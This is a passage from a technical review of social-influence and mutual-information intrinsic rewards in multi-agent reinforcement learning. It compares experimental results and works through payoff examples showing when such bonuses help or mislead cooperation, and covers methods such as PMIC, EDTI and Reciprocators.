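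The search for good settings could also favour influence agents because they have more settings to tune, such as the weight of the influence reward, how quickly it rises and how many agents are influencers. Each extra combination is another chance of a lucky result. Jaques and colleagues gave the baselines an equally large search over the settings that both methods share. They also plotted each method's five best settings, with five runs of each, and the influence agents kept their advantage. One lucky setting therefore cannot explain the results, although the plotted settings were still chosen for their performance.

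### Maximising an estimate directly

Cuervo and Alzate used more runs and a different method. They included an estimate of the mutual information between each agent's behaviour and that of its neighbours in the agent's policy loss, rather than giving the agent an extra reward, so training increased the estimate directly by following its gradient. The comparison agents used the same system with the weight on this term set to zero. Each condition had 30 independent runs of 10 million steps.

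Ten agents played a commons game much like Harvest. At each step, the chance that an apple grows back is 0%, 1%, 5% or 10%, depending on how many apples remain within two cells. The beam removes its target for 25 steps. Cuervo and Alzate measured utility (the average number of apples per agent), equity (which is 1 when all agents collect the same number) and peace (the average share of agents in play). The last row of the table gives their sustainability score divided by the 1,000 steps it covers.

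| Measure at the end of training | Without the information term | With the information term |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | 212 | 293 |
| Equity | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Peace | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Average number of apples in the field | 84.5 | 98.5 |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance. The standard deviation of utility across runs was about 17 apples without the term and 7 with it, while the gap between the two conditions was 82 apples.

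Agents trained with the information term also seem to have harvested with restraint. On average, about eight of the ten were in play, against five without the term, so the extra apples did not come from shutting rivals out. Each active agent collected about 0.42 apples per step without the term and 0.36 with it (utility divided by the share of time in play), even though there were more apples in the field.

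Both groups at first learned to harvest faster and faster, depleted the apples after about a million steps, and then started shooting each other. After about 2.7 million steps, shooting kept increasing in the comparison group but began to decline in the group with the information term. Cuervo and Alzate suggest that competitive behaviour is a trap in this game, and that the information term helps agents escape it.

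They also report that a "cooperation index" rose from 3.0 to 14.5. This adds little evidence, because the index multiplies utility by the estimated mutual information between agents, and training raises that estimate directly. Utility rose by only 39%, so most of the nearly fivefold increase comes from the information estimate.

The comparison has only one baseline, a version of the widely used policy-gradient algorithm PPO, and neither system's settings were tuned. Utility was still rising in both groups when training stopped, so the baseline might have caught up. As the section on the marginal explained, the estimator also does not really measure the mutual information between actions. The result is good evidence that the extra term helped in this game, but much weaker evidence that mutual information was the reason.

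### Tests by other researchers

In *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, Heemskerk (2020) tried to speed up training by combining two kinds of intrinsic reward, curiosity, which drives agents to seek out what they cannot yet predict, and empowerment, the family that includes the influence reward. Heemskerk used PPO to compare several types of model in Cleanup and Harvest, with and without intrinsic rewards, and found no conclusive evidence that these rewards changed the outcome. PPO agents also did not succeed in Harvest at all, which makes that game a poor test of any bonus added to them.

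Heemskerk notes that both findings hold only for untuned settings. This matters a great deal for influence rewards because the best weights that Jaques and colleagues found varied by a factor of about 33, so a weight chosen without a search could easily be far too small or too large. The thesis therefore suggests that intrinsic rewards of this kind don't work without tuning, but leaves open whether they work with it.

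Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, tuned each method and trained groups of five agents on Cleanup and Harvest. They gave the influence agents a model of others, following the original design. In Cleanup, the influence agents did only marginally better than plain PPO agents and about as well as agents with a curiosity reward. Agents that weighed others' rewards against their own did much better than all three. In Harvest, most methods scored about the same. Xiang and colleagues had chosen Harvest as a game without mixed motives, arguing that every agent has an incentive to harvest sustainably. The analysis in *SocialJax*, however, treats it as a social dilemma. Xiang and colleagues conclude from the similar scores that researchers need to test such methods in games with mixed motives.

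This is the closest test to a replication, but it trained agents for at most one million steps. In the original experiments with a model of others, the influence weight rose over 40 million steps in Cleanup and 226 million in Harvest. Xiang and colleagues were studying agents that learn from little data, so their results are more informative about early learning than about performance after long training. They also picked the best of up to 200 checkpoints for each method by its score on the test episodes, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate, and they report no repeated training runs.

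Kong and colleagues used the influence reward as a baseline for their own method, LASE, in which agents give part of their reward to others whose actions helped them. They ran five seeds in four games. The influence reward hardly raised the group's return in Cleanup or in a game where agents can take each other's coins. They also tested larger versions of two games with eight agents, with these total rewards:

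| Method | Cleanup | Snowdrift |
|---|---|---|
| Plain learner (A2C) | 0.1 | 135.0 |
| Influence reward | 3.5 | 207.5 |
| Inequity aversion | 20.8 | 227.8 |
| LASE | 56.5 | 232.6 |

In the snowdrift game, clearing a drift gives every agent a reward of 6 and subtracts 4 from the reward of the agent that clears it. An agent that clears a drift alone therefore gains 2, but it would gain 6 if another agent cleared it. The influence reward helped considerably in this game. In Cleanup, where cleaning earns an agent nothing directly, eight agents with the influence reward collected 3.5 apples in total. These results fit the idea that influence rewards help when each agent already has some reason to contribute, but two games are too few to establish that.

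The contrast with the original Cleanup results may also come from changes to the game. Kong and colleagues removed the cleaning beam, so agents had to walk to each piece of waste. They also used short episodes and gave agents a narrow field of view, which left them fewer chances to respond to each other. The paper gives detailed settings for LASE but not for the influence reward, so it is unclear how well that baseline was tuned.

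Equality scores can be misleading. In the smaller Cleanup game, the influence agents had the highest equality of any method, 0.89, mainly because none of them collected much. In Cuervo and Alzate's game, equality and total reward rose together, which is more convincing.

Methods that use other agents' rewards did best in Cleanup in both of these later studies. Similarly, *SocialJax* varied how much of their rewards agents exchanged and found that some exchange was necessary for good outcomes in all of its environments. The most open version of Harvest required all agents to share a common reward. Agents trained with the influence reward do not exchange rewards, so if this finding holds generally, influence alone should not be enough for good outcomes.

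### Information or exploration

Even where the influence reward clearly helped, influence may not be the cause, because almost any extra reward changes how agents explore. In Cleanup, agents earn nothing until somebody cleans the river, so a bonus that keeps them trying new things could help them discover cleaning whether or not it measures influence. Xiang and colleagues found that a curiosity reward did as well as the influence reward, which is consistent with this explanation.

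The settings in the original experiments make it hard to separate the two effects. Agents also received a small bonus for random exploration, and the search chose its weight separately for each method. The weight for influence through actions was about a seventh of that for the visible-actions agents, while the weight for influence through messages was about twelve times that for the comparison agents. Jaques and colleagues were therefore comparing the best version of each method, which is a fair test of which works better but doesn't explain the difference well.

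The cleanest comparison is the Cleanup experiment in which agents learn a model of other agents. Agents with and without the influence reward had the same exploration bonus and learning rates, and those with the reward did better. The main remaining difference is that the agents with the reward had a much larger weight on predicting others' actions, which also trains the layer that the model shares with the policy. This probably does not explain the whole advantage, since the hyperparameter search could presumably have chosen a larger weight for the agents without the reward too.

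Agents can share information only if their behaviour varies, so maximising information also encourages exploration. Cuervo and Alzate suggest this is why their agents converged more slowly. They did not test whether a larger exploration bonus would have given the comparison agents the same benefit. Some later work deliberately combines the two effects. For example, *PIMAEX* (2025) proposes a reward for influencing other agents towards new situations.

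A simple control could separate the effect of influence from that of exploration. Comparison agents would receive a bonus with the same average size and the same rising weight, but taken from a different episode, so that it did not depend on whether they had influenced anyone. If they did as well as the influence agents, the benefit would have to come from exploration or from the noise the bonus adds. Neither Jaques and colleagues nor Cuervo and Alzate ran such a control.

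## When high mutual information goes with poor cooperation

Poor tuning and short training may explain some of the weak results in Cleanup and Harvest. But even a perfectly estimated mutual information reward can lead agents away from the best joint behaviour, because its formula contains no payoffs. Agents with highly correlated actions may still do badly together, even if, as Cuervo and Alzate hypothesize, such correlation is a feature of cooperative systems.

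### Payoffs do not enter the formula

In the L/R game, a pair that usually mismatched had the same mutual information as a pair that usually matched, and earned 8 less per round on average. The climbing game, another of Claus and Boutilier's 1998 games, shows how much larger the cost can be. *A Regularized Opponent Model with Maximum Entropy Objective* (2019) uses these payoffs, which both agents receive:

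| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose a shared random signal picks one of three joint actions with equal probability. The agents' average payoff is 7.67 if the joint actions are A/A, B/B and C/C, but −18.3 if they are A/B, B/A and C/C. The bonus is the same in both cases because the mutual information is 1.099 nats, the maximum for two agents with three actions each.

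The bonus can also increase what an agent loses by leaving a mediocre convention. Suppose a pair's signal picks B/B or C/C with equal probability. The agents average 6 and share 0.693 nats. If one of them tries A at random, its action gives no information about its partner's action, so it earns no bonus for that step. With a weight of 4, it loses 2.77 in bonus on top of whatever it loses in the game. The payoff of 11 appears only if both agents happen to try A at the same time. Li and colleagues argue more generally that constantly strengthening the correlation between agents can stop them from learning other joint behaviours.

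A posterior fitted to the partner's current behaviour doesn't help, because nothing in that behaviour leads it to predict A. *A Regularized Opponent Model with Maximum Entropy Objective* instead trains a model that is biased towards the partner's best action. In a repeated climbing game, the model converged on A before the partner did. The agent responded with A, which drew the partner towards A too.

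### When the best behaviour never varies

In many states there is one best joint action, and the agents should take it every time. If they do, their actions have zero mutual information, like those of the pair that always plays L, so the bonus favours mixing the best joint action with worse ones.

Suppose two agents receive 11 if both choose A and 7 if both choose B, and a shared signal tells them which to choose, so that they never mismatch. If the signal picks A with probability $p$, the average payoff is $7+4p$ and the mutual information is the entropy of the signal's choice. With a weight $\beta$ on the bonus, the agents maximise

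$$7+4p+\beta\big[-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4/\beta}}$$

With $\beta=4$, the best mix picks A 73% of the time and returns 9.92 instead of 11. The agents give up 1.08 in payoff for a bonus of 2.33.

| Weight $\beta$ | Share of A | Average payoff | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 11 | 0 |
| 1 | 98.2% | 10.93 | 0.090 |
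| 2 | 88.1% | 10.52 | 0.365 |
| 4 | 73.1% | 9.92 | 0.582 |
| 10 | 59.9% | 9.39 | 0.674 |

Choosing A every time is not optimal at any positive weight $\beta$. If the agents choose B in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of rounds, they lose $4\varepsilon$ but gain roughly $\beta\varepsilon\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, which is larger when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The loss is negligible at low weights, though. At $\beta=0.5$, the agents choose B about once in 3,000 rounds.

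The weight's effect depends on the ratio of the payoff difference to the weight. A weight of 0.1 is harmless when A's payoff is 4 higher than B's. When A's payoff is only 0.1 higher, the same weight again leads to A 73% of the time. A designer who doesn't know the payoff difference therefore can't tell in advance whether a weight is small enough to be harmless.

### Influence that harms the agent influenced

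Shah and colleagues object that an agent receives the influence reward for affecting others whether or not the effect benefits anyone. Suppose agent $j$ can reach an apple by a short path or a long one. If agent $i$ keeps out of the way, agent $j$ always takes the short path and agent $i$ has no influence. If agent $i$ blocks the short path in a random half of the rounds, agent $j$'s choice depends entirely on agent $i$, so agent $i$ receives a reward of 0.693 nats per round, even though the blocking makes agent $j$ walk further.

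In Jaques and colleagues' games, agents could gain influence by firing a beam at each other, which lowers the collective reward. The shooter loses 1 per shot. At an influence weight of 2.521, which worked best in Harvest for agents with their own models of others, a shot makes up for this loss if it shifts one neighbour's action probabilities by about 0.4 nats. Each hit also takes 50 from the target, so the influence agents' high collective rewards suggest that they rarely did this.

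Rewarding one agent's mutual information can also harm a third party. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a user in small gridworlds with walls and movable boxes. The assistant's reward was the mutual information between the user's next three moves and the state they led to, a version of empowerment computed under the user's actual policy. A bystander with its own goals shared the grid but was not part of the assistant's reward. They compared the bystander's empowerment with its level when the assistant moved at random.

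The trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what it could do. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the episode. In another, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant never moved the box because doing so would not have helped the user.

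These percentages are hard to interpret because they count even the smallest reduction. An assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander could also reduce the bystander's empowerment in up to half the layouts. The individual cases are better evidence that the harm is real. When the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps, one trained to infer the user's goal did worse than one rewarded for the user's empowerment, reducing the bystander's empowerment in 96% of layouts compared with 27%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant rewarded for empowerment had less incentive to freeze the bystander because its reward was calculated as if the bystander moved at random.

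Adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's reward helped the bystander, but the user earned significantly less. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the new one increased it in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest.

### The bonus as a guide to exploration

Researchers who propose these rewards can reply that the bonus only has to help agents find good joint behaviour, and that the task's reward then selects among what they find. For example, Kim and colleagues describe the shared signal in VM3-AC as a way to correlate exploration during training so that the agents can find a good set of joint policies, after which they can do without it.

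The example with payoffs of 11 and 7 partly supports them. If the pair has settled on always choosing B, the bonus with a weight of 4 makes it more attractive for both to choose A 73% of the time and B otherwise, which raises the average payoff from 7 to 9.92. Replacing the signal with its mean after training could then raise the payoff to 11. If the signal is a single normally distributed number and the agents choose A on one side of a threshold, the side that covers 73% of the distribution includes the mean, so the agents would always choose A.

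However, this calculation treats the pair as a single decision-maker. Suppose a mismatch gives a payoff of −30, as in the climbing game, and both agents always choose B. If one of them starts following the signal and chooses A in 10% of rounds, its average payoff falls from 7 to 3.3. It earns no bonus either, because its partner's action never varies. The bonus appears only once both agents respond to the signal, so neither gains by starting alone.

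The reply therefore works best when agents begin with varied behaviour. It also depends on the task reward being frequent and large enough to select among those behaviours.

### Lowering the weight during training

If the bonus is only a guide, the designer can reduce its weight to zero during training. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) studied this idea in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, for a single agent that receives advice of unknown quality. The agent learns one set of values from the task's reward and another from the advice. When choosing actions, it adds the advice values to the task values, with a weight that shrinks to zero. Good advice sped up learning, and misleading advice did not stop the agent from reaching the optimal policy.

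The weight on the intrinsic reward has to reach zero, because lowering it until the problem disappears does not in general preserve the optimal policy. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) note this in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, and it is consistent with the table above. They add that reducing the weight to zero works by removing the bonus, along with its benefits, for part of the training. Choosing when to reduce the weight also involves guesswork. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a fixed schedule keeps bad advice for too long and may drop good advice too early.

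With two agents, removing the bonus removes the incentive to mix actions, but the agents may keep mixing. Suppose the pair has learned to follow a signal that picks A 73% of the time, and the bonus weight then falls to zero. When the signal picks B, an agent that switches to A alone gets −30 instead of 7, so both keep following the signal and earn 9.92. A pair that always chooses B is stuck for the same reason. Without a signal, A is the better choice only if the partner chooses it in more than 47% of rounds. Reducing the weight therefore corrects the agents' objective, but they still have to change their behavior together to maximize it.

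Another remedy changes the form of the bonus. Potential-based shaping pays an agent

$$F=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Over an episode the payments cancel except for a term that the agent cannot affect, provided $\Phi$ is set to zero at the end. Forbes and colleagues mention a simulated bicycle that earned a bonus for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles. With a potential-based bonus, going round in circles would earn nothing overall.

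Forbes and colleagues convert learned bonuses into this form. The basic version, as described in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), subtracts all the agent's accumulated intrinsic reward at the last step of an episode. The guarantee requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's future actions, and Forbes and colleagues say most empowerment-type bonuses fail this condition. A one-step influence reward might satisfy it.

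But the guarantee would not solve the problem for two agents. Forbes and colleagues cite a proof that potential-based shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria (joint behaviours in which no agent gains by changing alone) unchanged. Both agents always choosing B is one such equilibrium, so the shaping preserves the bad convention as well as the good one.

Jaques and colleagues raised the weight on the bonus and left it high, so the full bonus still shaped their final policies. A schedule that raised the weight and then lowered it would deal with both the untrained predictor and the distorted goal, but it would add settings to tune.

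### How PMIC separates good coordination from bad

Li and colleagues proposed Progressive Mutual Information Collaboration (PMIC), which rewards dependence like that in the agents' better episodes and penalises dependence like that in their worse ones.

Their motivating example is a game called Wildlife Rescue, whose payoffs closely follow the climbing game. Two agents have 60 steps to rescue a tiger, a deer or a cat. An agent that catches an animal can hold it for 8 steps while it waits for the other agent. Both agents receive the same reward at the end:

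| What the two agents have caught | Reward to each |
|---|---|
| Both have the tiger | 11 |
| Both have the deer | 7 |
| One has the deer, the other the cat | 6 |
| Both have the cat | 5 |
| One has the cat, the other the tiger or nothing | 0 |
| Neither has anything | 0 |
| One has the tiger, the other the deer or nothing | −30 |
| One has the deer, the other nothing | −30 or −10, depending on which agent has the deer |

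The agents should always rescue the tiger together, but a failed attempt usually brings a penalty of 30. *QSIM* (2026), which tests algorithms on a version of the climbing game, notes that because of this risk, many of them fail to settle on the best joint action or settle on safer ones.

Li and colleagues trained agents with VM3-AC, Signal Instructed Coordination (SIC) and PMIC, and examined 1,000 episodes from each of ten training runs per method. Agents trained with VM3-AC and SIC were more likely than those trained with PMIC to end up rescuing the deer or the cat. These inferior rescues also scored high on VM3-AC's and SIC's own measures of dependence, sometimes higher than rescuing the tiger. In these two methods, therefore, only the task's reward favored the tiger.

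However, mutual information doesn't fully explain VM3-AC's failures. In Wildlife Rescue, its standard form never rescued an animal, and neither did the multi-agent version of soft actor-critic, even with the entropy bonus set to zero. Both use the lower of two value estimates, which can make agents underestimate successes in a game where penalties are large and successes are rare. When Li and colleagues removed the second estimate for their comparison, the agents began to earn positive rewards. Adding a second estimate to MADDPG, which normally has one, made it perform much worse.

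### A criterion, two buffers and two bounds

PMIC measures the mutual information between the state $s$ and the joint action $u$, which Li and colleagues split into three terms:

$$I(s;u)=H(u)-H(u_i\mid s)-H(u_{-i}\mid u_i,s)$$

Here $u_i$ is agent $i$'s action and $u_{-i}$ is the other agents' actions. The criterion is high when the team does many different things overall, agent $i$'s action is predictable from the state, and the other agents' actions are predictable from the state and agent $i$'s action.

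This removes much of the penalty on deterministic behaviour. If A/A is best in one state and B/B in another, and the two states are equally common, a team that always makes the best choice scores 0.693, even though the mutual information between its agents' actions given the state is zero. The same team would still score zero if one joint action were best in every state. The criterion also doesn't require the agents to depend on each other. If agent 1 follows the state and agent 2 never varies its action, the team still scores 0.693.

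PMIC sorts episodes into two buffers according to their total reward, or return. An episode enters the positive buffer if its return is higher than both the average of recent episodes and the lowest return already in the buffer. Once the buffer is full, new entries replace those with the lowest returns. Every other episode goes into the negative buffer, where new episodes replace the oldest.

The standard for a good episode rises as the agents improve. While most attempts fail, a deer rescue counts as good. Once the pair rescues the deer every time, its return never exceeds its average, so new deer rescues go into the negative buffer. This probably helps the agents escape inferior conventions. But once they always earn 11 by rescuing the tiger, new tiger rescues also go into the negative buffer, and the task's reward has to keep the agents from drifting away from the tiger.

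Li and colleagues train a lower-bound estimator on the positive buffer, using the softplus objective they attribute to MINE, and an upper-bound estimator, CLUB, on the negative buffer. At each step, both score the current state and joint action, and every agent receives

$$r^{\text{PMIC}}=\beta_{+}\,I_{\text{lower}}(s;u)-\beta_{-}\,I_{\text{upper}}(s;u)$$

in addition to the task's reward. The estimators learn from selected episodes but score the agents' current behaviour, so the bonus works partly as a measure of resemblance to good and bad episodes.

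Li and colleagues trained the lower-bound estimator only on episodes in which both agents rescued the tiger, then used it to guide new agents from the start. The new agents quickly learned to rescue the tiger. When the estimator was trained only on cat rescues, the agents learned to rescue the cat. This is the clearest experimental evidence of payoff-blindness, because only the training episodes changed. In another test, Li and colleagues began penalising mutual information two million steps into training, after the agents had settled on an inferior rescue. These agents' rewards gradually rose above those of agents trained without the penalty.

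### Results and ablations

Li and colleagues added PMIC to MADDPG and ran ten training runs on each of six tasks: Wildlife Rescue, cooperative navigation, and predator–prey with 3, 6, 12 and 24 predators. PMIC beat the other methods on all six. With 24 predators, only PMIC and VM3-AC learned to cooperate, and VM3-AC took three times as long. PMIC also beat the other methods on two simulated robot tasks where different agents control different joints, with ten runs each. On six StarCraft maps, with five runs each, adding PMIC to the role-based method RODE improved its performance.

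PMIC also runs faster than VM3-AC, which needs predictions for every pair of agents. On a simulated robot with six agents, 1,000 time steps took 31 seconds with PMIC, 24 with MADDPG alone and 183 with VM3-AC.

In ablation tests, rewarding good dependence and penalising bad dependence together worked better than either alone. Replacing the sorted buffers with an ordinary one lowered performance, because the estimators could no longer distinguish better behaviour from worse. Replacing the lower-bound estimator with an ordinary one made little difference, so the gains seem to come from the sorting and the choice of criterion. Li and colleagues also tried other kinds of mutual information in PMIC, including that between two agents' actions, but mutual information between state and joint action worked best.

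Li and colleagues added several kinds of mutual information to MADDPG as bonuses and only maximised them, without any sorting. This made MADDPG worse when the task's rewards were sparse. They suggest that the bonus then guides the agents more than the task does, and quickly draws them into inferior conventions. The argument that the task's reward selects good behaviour is therefore weakest when that reward is sparse, which is when designers most want a bonus.

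The comparison in Wildlife Rescue is weaker evidence. Li and colleagues chose a weight of 0.001 by search for both VM3-AC and SIC in that game. The reward comes after 60 steps and the discount factor is 0.95, so the difference between the rewards for the tiger and the deer is only 0.18 when discounted to the start of an episode. A steady bonus of 0.693 nats per step would outweigh that difference if its weight were above about 0.014. At 0.001, the agents would have to share far more information for the bonus to outweigh it. Some of the inferior rescues may be due to the game's difficulty. The researchers compare these methods with PMIC, but showing that the bonus did harm would require a comparison with no bonus.

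PMIC also depends on how the designer weights its two terms:

| Task | Weight on good dependence | Weight on bad dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife Rescue | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Cooperative navigation | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Predator–prey, 12 predators | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Simulated robot, 2 agents | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

Performance fell when either weight was too large or too small. Li and colleagues suggest a larger penalty when a task has several competing conventions, as Wildlife Rescue does, and a larger reward when the agents can improve smoothly. The buffer size also matters, because very small buffers don't represent the agents' behaviour well and very large ones adapt too slowly.

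Li and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no theory about whether PMIC converges or finds the best behaviour, that the two weights strongly affect the results, and that their way of sorting episodes is simple. For example, a good episode can contain poor stretches, so on the robot tasks they sorted segments of 50 steps instead. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related method that fits a reward to a ranking of episodes by their returns. Unlike PMIC, it comes with conditions under which the fitted reward doesn't change the optimal policy.

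### Additive bonuses and tuning

Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, called additive intrinsic rewards, including those based on mutual information, "brittle to tune". They also warned that when one agent explores, its partners may mistake the temporary drop in reward for failure and give up on coordinating.

One test of brittleness used a bonus other than mutual information, which rewards each agent for reaching states far in time from those it has already visited in the episode. In one task, eight agents had to pass each other in a narrow corridor. A weight of 0.1 on the bonus worked well, while 0.02 and 1 both lowered performance. The test supports the general point that adding a bonus to the task's reward can be brittle, but it provides little evidence about mutual information in particular.

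Son and colleagues avoid the fixed weight by comparing, at each step, how much an action improves on the team's previous performance with how far the agent's exploration exceeds a budget. The update uses the smaller of the two, so exploration has little effect when the task is going badly. With five training runs per task, their method stayed competitive on every task where they compared it with fixed weights. It still has its own settings, including how quickly the budget adjusts. Slow adjustment was more efficient in a simple balancing task, and fast adjustment was more efficient in the corridor.

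## Paying only for influence that helps

PMIC uses an information measure that ignores payoffs, and relies on the returns of past episodes to decide which dependence to reward. Other designs change the measure itself, so that the size of an agent's bonus depends on the results of its influence.

### Information compared with value

Wang and colleagues, whose two agents had to open a door for each other, tested a reward for information against a reward for value. Exploration via information-theoretic influence (EITI) uses the log ratio given earlier for an agent's effect on another's next state. If $x$ is the ratio inside that logarithm, agent 1 receives $r+u_1+\beta\ln x$, where $r$ is the team's reward and $u_1$ is a curiosity bonus that shrinks each time agent 1 revisits a state. Exploration via decision-theoretic influence (EDTI) estimates instead how much agent 1 changed agent 2's prospects:

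$$r+u_1+\beta\left[u_2+\gamma\left(1-\frac{p(s_2'\mid s_2,a_2)}{p(s_2'\mid s_1,s_2,a_1,a_2)}\right)V_2(s')\right]$$

Here $V_2(s')$ is agent 2's expected return from the next state, including both the team's reward and agent 2's own curiosity bonus.

The factor in round brackets is $1-1/x$, which never exceeds EITI's $\ln x$. In the L/R game, with agent 2's choice in place of its next state, a pair that matches in 90% of rounds has a factor of 0.444 for a match and −4 for a mismatch. The average is exactly zero, unlike that of EITI's $\ln x$, so influence alone earns nothing. Multiplying the factor by the payoff, 10 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, gives an average of 4. This is the pair's average payoff of 9 minus the 5 it would get if agent 2 ignored agent 1. A pair that matches in only 10% of rounds gets −4, although its mutual information is the same.

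Like mutual information, EDTI can give a higher total reward to a pair that coordinates less well. If both agents always pick L, agent 1 has no influence and the value term is zero. At a weight of 1, this perfect pair would receive only 10 per round, while the pair that matches in 90% of rounds would receive 13.

Both rewards require access to the other agents' states and actions during training, and EDTI also requires their curiosity bonuses and value functions. Wang and colleagues ran five training runs on each of five tasks with sparse rewards:

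| Task | What earns the team's reward |
|---|---|
| Pass | Two agents both get through a door that stays open only while someone stands on a switch |
| Secret room | Two agents reach one particular room out of three, each behind its own door |
| Push-box | Two agents move a box to the wall, and it moves only if both push the same way at once |
| Island | Two agents collect treasures worth 10 each, or hunt a beast worth 300 that would beat either alone |
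| Large island | Four agents do the same with a stronger beast worth 600 |

In the first task, EITI and EDTI learned much faster than the few alternatives that solved it. The influence reward of Jaques and colleagues did not solve it, even with a curiosity bonus added. EITI's reward picked out the switches and the door within 100 updates. EDTI's took about 2,100 because agent 2's value function has to become accurate first.

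In the secret room task, one switch opens all three doors, and each room contains a switch for its own door. The agents can therefore influence each other at six pairs of places, but only two of these lead to the reward. After 7,400 updates, EITI still rewarded all three doors equally. EDTI's reward had concentrated on the correct door, because agent 2's curiosity reward for the other rooms had faded, leaving only the task's reward in its value. EDTI agents did better here, but EITI did better where every opportunity for influence served the task.

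Push-box is a case of that kind. An agent pushing the box moves only if another pushes with it, so helping the other agent and influencing it are the same act. Both methods learned the task, while the alternatives earned almost no reward.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding agent 2's curiosity bonus and value directly to agent 1's reward, without the bracketed factor. This signal was noisy because both quantities also change through agent 2's own exploration. The improvement therefore seems to depend on isolating agent 1's contribution, not just on sharing rewards.

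### Returning influence in kind

All five tasks have a shared reward. When each agent instead has its own reward, an agent that earns a bonus for raising another's return can be exploited by a partner that never reciprocates. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) introduces agents called Reciprocators, which treat a partner as it has treated them.

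They adapt the value measure of Wang and colleagues to single actions. Agent 2's influence on agent 1 is the return agent 1 can expect after agent 2's actual action, minus what it could expect on average over agent 2's policy:

$$VI_{2\to1}=Q_1(s,a_1,a_2)-\sum_{a}\pi_2(a\mid s)\,Q_1(s,a_1,a)$$

If agent 1 is the Reciprocator, it keeps a running balance of what it owes:

$$B_t=B_{t-1}+VI_{2\to1}-VI_{1\to2}$$

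Its intrinsic reward at each step is $B_{t-1}\cdot VI_{1\to2}$. Suppose agent 2's action raises agent 1's expected return by 2, so the balance is 2. If agent 1 then raises agent 2's expected return by 1, it earns a bonus of 2 and the balance falls to 1. If agent 2 had instead lowered agent 1's expected return by 2, the balance would be −2, and agent 1 would earn the same bonus for lowering agent 2's expected return by 1. Rewarding agent 1 for returning both help and harm is meant to shape agent 2's learning, by making helpful actions bring agent 2 higher returns than harmful ones.

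A Reciprocator needs to see the full state and every agent's actions and rewards. It doesn't need to know how its partner learns, unlike some rival methods, which differentiate through the partner's learning step. Another rival method, MFOS, trains against the same opponents over many training runs.

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets about −1 if both keep cooperating and about −2 if both keep defecting. Two ordinary learners ended at −1.98. When an ordinary learner was paired with a Reciprocator, the ordinary learner ended at −1.06 and the Reciprocator at −1.03. MFOS scored slightly higher than the Reciprocator when the two were paired, −0.98 against −1.06.

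In a version where agents learned from sampled games, the Reciprocator's cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Once the partner cooperated reliably, its action no longer differed from its average action, so its measured influence fell to zero. As the bonus faded, the task reward dominated and the Reciprocator began to exploit its partner until the partner retaliated. The bonus gives no credit for steady cooperation because the partner's actions don't vary, which is also why a pair that always picks L has no mutual information. Zhou and colleagues reduce the problem by computing the average from older episodes, which also makes the average harder for a partner to manipulate.

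The other test was Coins, a grid game for two players. A player earns 1 for picking up any coin but loses 2 when the other player picks up a coin of the first player's colour. Over eight training runs, a Reciprocator led an ordinary learner to pick up mostly coins of its own colour, and both players earned positive rewards. Two Reciprocators earned about 8 each per 32 steps, compared with about 2 reported for an earlier method that models its opponent. Both tests involve two players who can see everything, and the researchers chose the weight on the bonus by hand. The results don't show whether the method would work in a game like Cleanup, where several agents with limited views would each need to track what they owe the others.

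### Influence towards new states

*PIMAEX* combines the two kinds of influence and adds a third. Agents send each other symbols, and agent $j$ earns, summed over every other agent $k$,

$$\alpha\, PI_{j\to k}+\beta\, PI_{j\to k}\,r_k+\gamma\, VI_{j\to k}$$

$PI$ is the influence of $j$'s symbol on $k$'s action probabilities, as in the message reward of Jaques and colleagues, and $VI$ is its influence on $k$'s expected return. The middle term, which is new, multiplies influence by the reward $r_k$ that agent $k$ then receives. Because $r_k$ includes a curiosity bonus for new states, an agent shares in the reward when it leads another to a new state.

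How well the middle term separates good influence from bad depends on how the designer measures influence. *PIMAEX* allows either the KL divergence or the log ratio for the action taken. In the L/R game, with exact probabilities, the average rewards are:

| Reward | Pair matches in 90% of rounds | Pair matches in 10% of rounds | Both always pick L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0 |
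| EDTI's value term | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| KL divergence times payoff | 3.31 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Log ratio times payoff | 5.29 | −1.61 | 0 |

The KL version still gives the badly coordinated pair a small bonus, while the log ratio penalises it.

The implementation estimates the marginal as an equally weighted average over the symbols that agent $j$ did not send, so an agent that always sends the same symbol can still earn influence reward.

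The test game has four agents, each with its own production line. At each step an agent can consume an item for a reward of 1, explore, or do nothing. Exploration earns nothing immediately, but if it succeeds, it eventually raises everyone's production. It is certain to succeed only if at least two agents explore at once. Agents trained on the task's reward alone got worse over time. Adding a curiosity bonus helped, and adding any one of the three influence terms helped more. The new middle term gave the highest total return and the most consistent results. With that term, two of the four agents did most of the exploring while the other two mostly consumed.

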